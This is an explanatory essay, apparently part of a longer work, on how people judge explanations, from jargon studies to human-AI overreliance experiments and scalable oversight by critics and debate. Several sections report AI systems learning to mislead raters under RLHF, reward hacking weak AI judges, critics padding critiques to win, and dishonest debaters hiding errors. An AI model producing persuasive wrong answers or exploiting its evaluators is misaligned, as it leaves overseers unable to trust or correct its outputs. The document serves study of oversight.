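### Neuroscience and jargon

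Non-experts can sometimes spot a gap in an explanation from the text alone, but research on jargon shows that technical terms can easily hide one.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others were circular, restating the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned brain activity in a way that added nothing to the reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, adults without training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations −0.73 on average without the mention of brain activity and 0.16 with it. Their average rating of the good explanations rose only from 0.86 to 0.90. The irrelevant neuroscience also misled students taking an introductory neuroscience course, but not experts. Later studies have found similar effects for other sciences and for mathematics, and the extra length of the explanations doesn't account for them.

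In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to test how jargon affects readers' satisfaction with explanations. One topic was why some candies give off sparks when crushed. The plain circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. The version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. On a scale from 1 to 7, added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, from 2.81. It made no detectable difference to explanations that described each step between cause and effect, which averaged 4.40 without jargon. Replacing ordinary words with jargon made these step-by-step explanations less satisfying.

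The proposed mechanism is that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that a technical term fills it. For example, a reader told that burning scented candles leads to bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" would take the unfamiliar phrase to be the missing link. Consistent with this, readers rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction.

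The effect remained when Cruz and Lombrozo replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", to rule out the possibility that readers had learned something from the terms. An impression of expertise can't fully explain the effect, because jargon also made writers sound more expert when their explanations were complete, but didn't make those explanations more satisfying.

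Readers had good reason to infer that an unfamiliar term stood for a real mechanism that somebody understands, because in an honest textbook it usually does. The inference fails when the author uses the term as decoration, and a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell the difference from the term alone. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that language models could learn to add jargon because people respond well to it.

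### Trying to explain it oneself

Two of the experiments tested remedies. In one, 1,026 people rated explanations and then spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells copy themselves. Unlike the circular explanations, the complete ones contained the answer. People then rated the original explanations again. The averages below follow from the statistical model that Cruz and Lombrozo report.

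| Explanation | Satisfaction before the question | Satisfaction after it |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The two circular explanations are equally empty, so an ideal judge would rate them the same. The question reduced the difference between their ratings from 0.96 points to 0.54. In the other experiment, 512 people read only circular explanations and then wrote their own. This cut the advantage of jargon by about half.

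In the table, people who had tried to produce an explanation, even if they failed, gave jargon less undeserved credit, but their judgement didn't otherwise improve. If they had become better at telling complete explanations from circular ones, the gap between the two should have grown. It stayed at about 0.7 points when both explanations had jargon, and shrank from 1.43 to 1.19 when neither did. The gap did grow when the circular explanation had jargon and the complete one was in plain words, which is the comparison where jargon does the most harm, but only from 0.47 to 0.65.

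Writing an explanation also taught people a little about how well they could explain, much as it does in experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. Only 22% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained any. The writers who dropped the jargon could not predict beforehand how good other people would find their explanations (the correlation was 0.06), but they could do so slightly after writing (0.16). However, the raters were also non-experts and gave higher ratings to explanations that kept the jargon, so the writers had become better at predicting the ratings of people whom jargon also misled.

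A failed attempt at an explanation probably helps only if the person notices that it failed. Someone who doesn't know what "base excision repair" does will get stuck at once when they try to explain it, which can show them a gap in their knowledge. But an attempt does little to expose a false belief. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students had all taken the grammar test before they marked other people's, and learned nothing from it, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question feels much like a right one. The person who works out £200 also gets an answer that feels right.

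### Missing knowledge, effort or time

A person who overlooks an error may lack the knowledge to see it or may not have used the knowledge they have. One way to find out which is to ask them to look again without telling them anything new. The Seldens' students improved a great deal when someone made them do this. Much of their trouble was therefore a lack of effort, which persistent questioning was enough to fix. Similarly, people catch more errors in their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them.

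Prompting alone won't help the students who watched the false physics video. They need to learn some physics or ask someone who knows it. How serious this problem is depends on how much a person would have to learn. Ten minutes of training was enough for the card puzzles, but the unit distance proof requires a graduate course. When there is that much to learn, most people are better off evaluating the source.

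The journal reviewers are harder to classify. Schroter and colleagues trained some of them, with only small effects, so ignorance of research methods may not have been the main obstacle. Lack of time is a plausible cause, since reviewers are usually unpaid and fit the work in around their jobs. If so, the remedy is to give them more time or less to check, for instance by having a statistician read only the statistics, but neither *BMJ* trial tested that.

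Sometimes a person can't perform a task and watch it closely at once. Dunning describes a class of 95 medical students who took a resuscitation test, which 36 failed. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves. Another 14 realised it after watching the video, without any further training. The remaining 19 still thought they had passed, and they probably needed somebody to teach them what good resuscitation looks like.

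## What happens when people are given an AI's reasons

AI systems that give advice often explain it too, partly to help people notice when the advice is wrong. Computer scientists have run many experiments to test whether this works. The experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch.

### The standard experiment

Participants answer a question about a case, such as a loan application or a film review, with a recommended answer from an AI system. Some also see an explanation for the recommendation. All of them make the final decision themselves. In the best designs, another group works without the AI, and the experimenters score the AI's answers separately.

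*Overreliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. A person and an AI achieve *complementary performance* if they do better together than either does alone. Doing better than the person alone is much easier, because a person who is worse than the AI at the task can do it by accepting every recommendation.

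Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, and the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others. If the person accepts recommendations at random, the pair is right 80% of the time, however many the person accepts. If the person keeps every right recommendation and redoes every wrong one, the pair is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the time. To do better than 80%, the person has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones at least some of the time.

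A good judge can still fail this test. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 60%. The person rejects half of the AI's wrong recommendations and only 5% of its right ones, and uses their own answer in those cases. This person judges the recommendations far better than chance, but the pair is right 94.6% of the time, slightly less than the AI alone.

The usual measure of overreliance can also count a sensible decision as a mistake, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Someone who accepts a recommendation because the AI is more likely to be right than they are has decided well, even if the AI turns out to be wrong this time. Comparing the overreliance of two groups who see the same wrong answers is more informative.

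### Influential features and paths through mazes

By 2023, some experiments had found that explanations helped, and many had found that they didn't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper listed 29 study-task combinations. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the person and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the two together did not outperform both. In the remaining three, the two together outperformed both, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

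In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features of the case had influenced the AI most. For example, the explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might list age and earlier arrests as factors that raised the estimated risk. Such a list can accurately explain how the system reached its prediction, but a judge needs to know whether the prediction is correct, which the list doesn't establish.

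Fok and Weld illustrate the problem with the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but someone who looked only at the highlights would have no reason to doubt the AI's answer.

Seeing which features influenced an AI's answer sometimes exposes a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because AI systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects an answer because of its explanation may reject a correct one. Even when they are right to reject the answer, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

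A highlighted path through a maze is different because it is a certificate, like a finished map colouring. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. The path also stops being a certificate if the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would then help very little, while the shortest paths to all three would help a lot, because people could compare them.

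### Five maze studies

The maze entry in their list comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI recommended an exit. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

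| New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 170 | A highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Written directions led to more overreliance in medium and hard mazes |
| 31 | How obvious the highlighting made a mistake | The more obvious the mistake, the less overreliance |
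| 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for help with medium mazes than with easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

The second and third studies also reused participants from earlier ones for comparison. In the third, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw the blue path, and each was shown about three wrong answers.

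Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people choose whether to accept the AI's answer, check it or solve the maze themselves by weighing the effort of each against what they expect to gain. For someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, catching every mistake is worth at most 10 cents a maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. A highlighted path saves a lot of effort in a hard maze but almost none in an easy one, where solving the maze is about as quick as checking the path. Written directions save little in either, because the reader has to work through the maze turn by turn.

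This would explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the fat content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that few existing techniques produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggested that researchers may need to build some that do.

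The effect of the bonus is the best evidence that people choose how carefully to check, because the bonus didn't change how hard the mazes and paths were. The effect of written directions is harder to interpret, since some people may have decided not to follow them while others may have tried and lost their place. The simulated AI was also unusually helpful, because its explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible mistake, whereas a real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks correct.

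### Is the thesis circular?

Fok and Weld concede that their thesis "may appear self-evident". It would be circular if the only way to tell whether an explanation allows verification were to see whether people do better with it. They sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were out, and some of their choices are debatable. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, they classed a written argument as not allowing verification and a conversation with a language model as allowing it. They may be right, since people can ask the model about a missing step, but someone who didn't know the results might have sorted the two differently.

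The maze studies largely avoid this problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues decided in advance which explanations were easier to check, and registered most of their predictions before collecting the data. One of these predictions, that highlighted paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, was wrong, so the account isn't true by definition. However, none of their hypotheses compares a person and AI working together with either one alone, so their results are good evidence about overreliance but weaker evidence about complementary performance.

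The thesis also implies that explanations will add little when nobody can check the answer yet. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that haven't happened, so no explanation can verify the prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested similar questions with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants read a few facts about a person and judged whether the person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student had passed a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive.

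Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. This fits the thesis. The experiment had no group without AI help, so it can't show whether people do better with the AI than alone.

### Averages over many experiments

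Two large reviews, from 2024 and 2026, combine results from many experiments and report differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

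Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. Pairs tended to beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 90%, while people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pairs 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, this supports the argument that judging takes the same skill as producing. But an AI that is much better than the person is also harder to beat, even for a pair in which the person judges well.

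The newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents do most of the reviewing and repeat it as new studies appear. By October 2026, it had combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the older review, human-AI pairs overall did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

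Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it didn't (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier review, because the gains don't show that people judged the AI's answers more accurately. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such benefit when people working with the AI had to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They also treat the comparison as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

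Pairs did better, relative to the person or the AI alone, when they divided the work. The thesis about verification doesn't cover this arrangement because it concerns people who receive advice and then decide. It also barely applies to tasks such as writing a story, which have no single right answer to verify. In the 2024 review, pairs did slightly better on creative tasks than either the person or the AI alone, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

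### Fluent arguments that helped

The most favourable result for AI explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave each of 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 would be right on six and wrong on four. Each of four groups of 20 saw ChatGPT-5's answers in a different form.

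| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only increased trust, people would have corrected fewer. This was the only group more accurate than the AI, at 72.5% compared with 60%. Nobody answered the questions without help, so it isn't certain that people and the AI did better together than either would alone, but it would be surprising if people alone had scored above 72.5%. The groups were small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for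 accuracy and for correcting mistakes, which looks like a copying error.

Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for questions like these as not allowing verification. Their thesis could still hold if ChatGPT-5's explanations did allow it, which is plausible because a reader can compare each step with the printed question. But a reader can check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less. Whether an explanation can be checked seems to depend on both the task and how well the explanation is written, which makes the thesis harder to apply in advance.

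Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, in words or as a map of the influential parts of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those without help got 24.6% right, while groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without further information, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI alone got 60%. A verbal explanation of a visual pattern may be hard to check, much as written directions through a maze are hard to follow.

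### Sources and evidence

A source can let people check a factual answer even if they know nothing about the subject. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people thought aloud while they each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. In the first part of the study, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it nine of those times. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant believed the answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking sources.

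Participants checked sources 30 times across the study, and in four of those cases they still agreed with a wrong answer. Some participants also caught contradictions in an explanation without looking anything up. For example, ChatGPT said both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice.

Outside such studies, people may not open the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, they asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong, and each claim came with two pieces of evidence, one click away on the same page. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both.

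Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Whether they also saw a written explanation, and what kind, made no significant difference to how well they did this. But explanations reduced how many people opened all the evidence, from 83% in the group without one to 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Warren and colleagues think an explanation was often enough for people to decide.

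*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking, in an experiment with 80 people. People who read the explanations were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people both was no better than showing them search results alone.

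### Programmers, doctors and spreadsheets

Most participants in these experiments are members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for a small payment. Experts know more, so they should be able to check explanations that a layperson can't. For example, a radiologist can examine a highlighted patch of a scan for signs of a tumour, but a patient wouldn't know what to look for. Fok and Weld allow for this by saying that verification requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a solution.

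There is less evidence on experts, and it is not very encouraging. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program, such as that sorting a list leaves its length unchanged. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If correct and incorrect assertions were equally common, the programmers would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations in ordinary English did not help overall. Poor ones lowered the odds of an accurate judgement by 42% and made the programmers more confident.

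Doctors can also follow bad advice. Fok and Weld's list includes a study of clinicians choosing treatments for sepsis. Showing them which features most influenced the AI's recommendation did not make the clinicians and the AI perform better together than either did alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were less affected but not immune. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether a checkable explanation would have protected them. Testing that would require giving experts and novices the same explanations, some easy to check and some not.

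Changing the form of an explanation may help people who lack expertise. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users analysing data, suggests that people may judge code more reliably from something other than a written description. It cites work on spreadsheets that splits AI-written code into extra columns showing intermediate results. Someone who can't read the code can still notice, for example, that the monthly totals exceed the figure for the whole year.

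## Explanations made to convince, and help for the judge

In most experiments on AI advice, nobody had selected wrong explanations for being hard to catch. Companies can come close to doing this when they train chatbots partly on people's ratings. This training makes the kinds of answer people approved of more common, and that can include wrong explanations. A judge (the person or AI system evaluating an explanation) may therefore do well on ordinary explanations and badly on ones made to win approval.

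### What selection does to a judge

Suppose a system writes 100 explanations, half of them right, and a judge accepts 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. If the system can predict the judge's verdicts and shows only the 60 explanations the judge would accept, the judge accepts them all. A quarter of the accepted explanations are wrong either way, so the filtering has done no harm yet. But the judge's scrutiny no longer adds anything, and the judge can't tell right from wrong among these 60 any better than by guessing.

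Harm begins when the system writes more of the kind of wrong explanation that the judge accepted. If all 50 of its wrong explanations are of that kind, more than half of the 95 explanations the judge accepts are wrong, even though the judge is no more careless than before.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a version with scores instead of verdicts. A system writes N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score from the judge. Each candidate has a score P and a true quality G. Both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

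G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is the part of quality that the judge's score misses. Picking the highest P reveals nothing about Z, which therefore averages zero for the chosen candidate. So

expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected highest score among N.

An imperfect judge gets only a share ρ of the gain that a perfect judge, with a ρ of 1, would get. The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but if ρ is 0.5, the chosen candidate's true quality is on average only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Extra candidates make up for a weak judge very slowly. A judge with a ρ of 0.5 needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from 10.

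In this model, selection never makes the result worse, and a given score means the same whether the explanation was the only candidate or the best of a thousand. Both follow from the assumptions that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed population and that the judge's errors follow the same pattern among the highest scores as everywhere else.

A system that learns from the judge's scores breaks both assumptions. It changes the population of candidates, and it can learn to raise P through features unrelated to G, such as length or a confident tone. Simply selecting the highest-scoring candidates can also go wrong if the top scores tend to go to unusual candidates that the judge misreads. Reddy and Karmakar showed this with tiny computer programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. One judge looked only at surface features. The true quality of its picks peaked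 when it chose from about 512 candidates. With 2,048 candidates, it had fallen to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.08 of a program picked at random. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83.

With a richer set of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. The correlation is also a poor guide outside the model. In one test, AI judges whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the truth still achieved 74% of the possible gain from choosing among 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the best ones.

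### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging a model's answers. Because asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, developers usually train the model against an automatic stand-in for human raters. Wen and colleagues trained small language models this way, then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

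In one task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run their own tests on it.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of the wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% for the reading questions and from 30% to 48% for the programs. On the reading questions, people misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models', so they had not become lazier.

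The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found the models' invented evidence more convincing. The models' programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. The students mostly wrote a few simple tests for each program, and the stand-in had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the training code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The stand-in for human raters was never given the story. The model could therefore earn a better score only by sounding convincing.

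They corrected these faults for one of the reading experiments, and also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time the model's accuracy rose to more than 70% during training, and they found no sign that it was learning to mislead. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team replied that it is realistic for a rater not to have the full story, because people with limited time can't check long sources either.

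The measurements on people are still valid, because the faults were in the training, not in how people judged the answers. They show that arguments optimised against a judge who can't check the facts can also fool people who have the text but only three minutes to use it. They are not good evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or of how large the effect is. The programming result is less doubtful, but nobody has retested it. Neither side disputes that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

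### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. One group was made up of elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the political issues and were paid to research them. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

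The political questions had no agreed right answer, so these results don't show that people came to believe more falsehoods. Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying more information than a person can. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the experimenters held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. A reader who gets several hundred words of factual claims in each reply can't check many of them.

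### A critic, and a writer trained to be checked

Another AI system can help the judge by pointing out possible errors. People who look for errors unaided often miss most of them, and a critic gives them specific points to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics also report problems that don't exist.

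Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models judging the answers of stronger ones. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. In the failed pairs, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony. They had moved from direct to indirect evaluation, relying on a source no better than they were. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

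A critic can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy rose and then fell. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct.

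But in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also keeps the critic from explaining a complicated error properly.

One can also train the system that writes the explanation. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write mathematical solutions that a smaller model could check, and people found the solutions easier to check too. Wen's experiments also trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge, but had the opposite result. A likely reason is that Kirchner's judge was learning as well, so a trick that fooled it once might not work again, while Wen's stand-in for human raters stayed the same. Reddy and Karmakar warn that easily checked formats may exclude sound ideas that are hard to express in them.

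### One passage from a long story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so an honest debater should usually win, as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

This invented example follows the rules of the main experiments. Two debaters have read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. The judge hasn't read it but must decide whether the captain knew the ship was short of oxygen when he ordered his crew into their sleeping pods.

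One debater argues that the captain didn't know about the oxygen shortage, and quotes what he says when the crew wakes up: "Nobody told me about the oxygen." A program confirms that the story contains these words, and the judge starts to believe the captain. The other debater argues that the captain was lying, and quotes an earlier passage: "He read the gauge again. Nine days of air, forty days to port. He ordered the crew to their pods." The program confirms this quote too, and the judge only has to notice that there were fewer days of air than days to port.

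A single adviser assigned to the false answer would have told the judge only about the captain's denial. Debate helps because the opponent searches the story and the judge only has to check what the opponent finds. The quotation supports the opponent's answer but doesn't prove it, since a later page might reveal that the gauge was broken. If the first debater knows the story well, they would quote such a page, so the judge can treat their failure to do so as further evidence. This evidence is weaker if the debater knows the story less well. Some questions, such as whether the author sympathises with the captain, may have no passage that settles them.

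Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates like this with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debating team. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Among the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46%, and the judge had stopped too early in a third. With the language model GPT-4 as debater, debate did no better than a single adviser.

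A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters on stories from the same collection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% after consulting one AI adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In earlier work, people who could read the texts had scored 89% on similar questions, so the debates made up for most of what the judges couldn't see.

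Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one a simulated judge rated highest. AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser did this, as expected when arguments are selected for persuasiveness, but more accurate when both debaters did it. Becoming more persuasive helped debaters defend right answers more than wrong ones, perhaps because the story contains more good evidence for the right ones.

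These experiments probably overstate how well debate would work elsewhere. A lone adviser who has to defend a falsehood half the time is unusually bad. The judges also lacked the text, so the debaters could help them just by finding the relevant lines. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

### Debates with nothing to quote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on questions of fact, where no program could verify quotations. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each person judged only one debate.

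Debate corrected some false beliefs, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser did not, and accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the 57.6% after debate is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people. When other participants read a debate and then answered a related question that it hadn't covered, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

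Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges, which began with far more knowledge, improved less reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The gap between 88% in Khan's experiment and 57.6% here has several possible causes, including harder questions and judges who began with false beliefs. The verified quotations in Khan's experiment probably also contributed. A judge who reads two confident accounts of mirror life and cannot check either has to rely mostly on how well each side argues.

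Relying on that is risky. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective puzzles. Devices such as jargon, extra length and fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

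### Following one branch of an argument

Debaters can also help a judge by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a long, complicated change to a piece of software. A second system claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first goes through the function step by step to show the result is right. The second objects to one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

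*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system can reach an answer in a short series of steps even when an argument that a person could check would be far too long to write out. So the debaters split the question into smaller ones, pick one, and repeat until they reach a question the judge can decide. The judge sees only one branch of a very large tree of questions. This works if a debater who knows that the argument is wrong can lead the judge to the branch with the mistake.

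### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that this condition often fails. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

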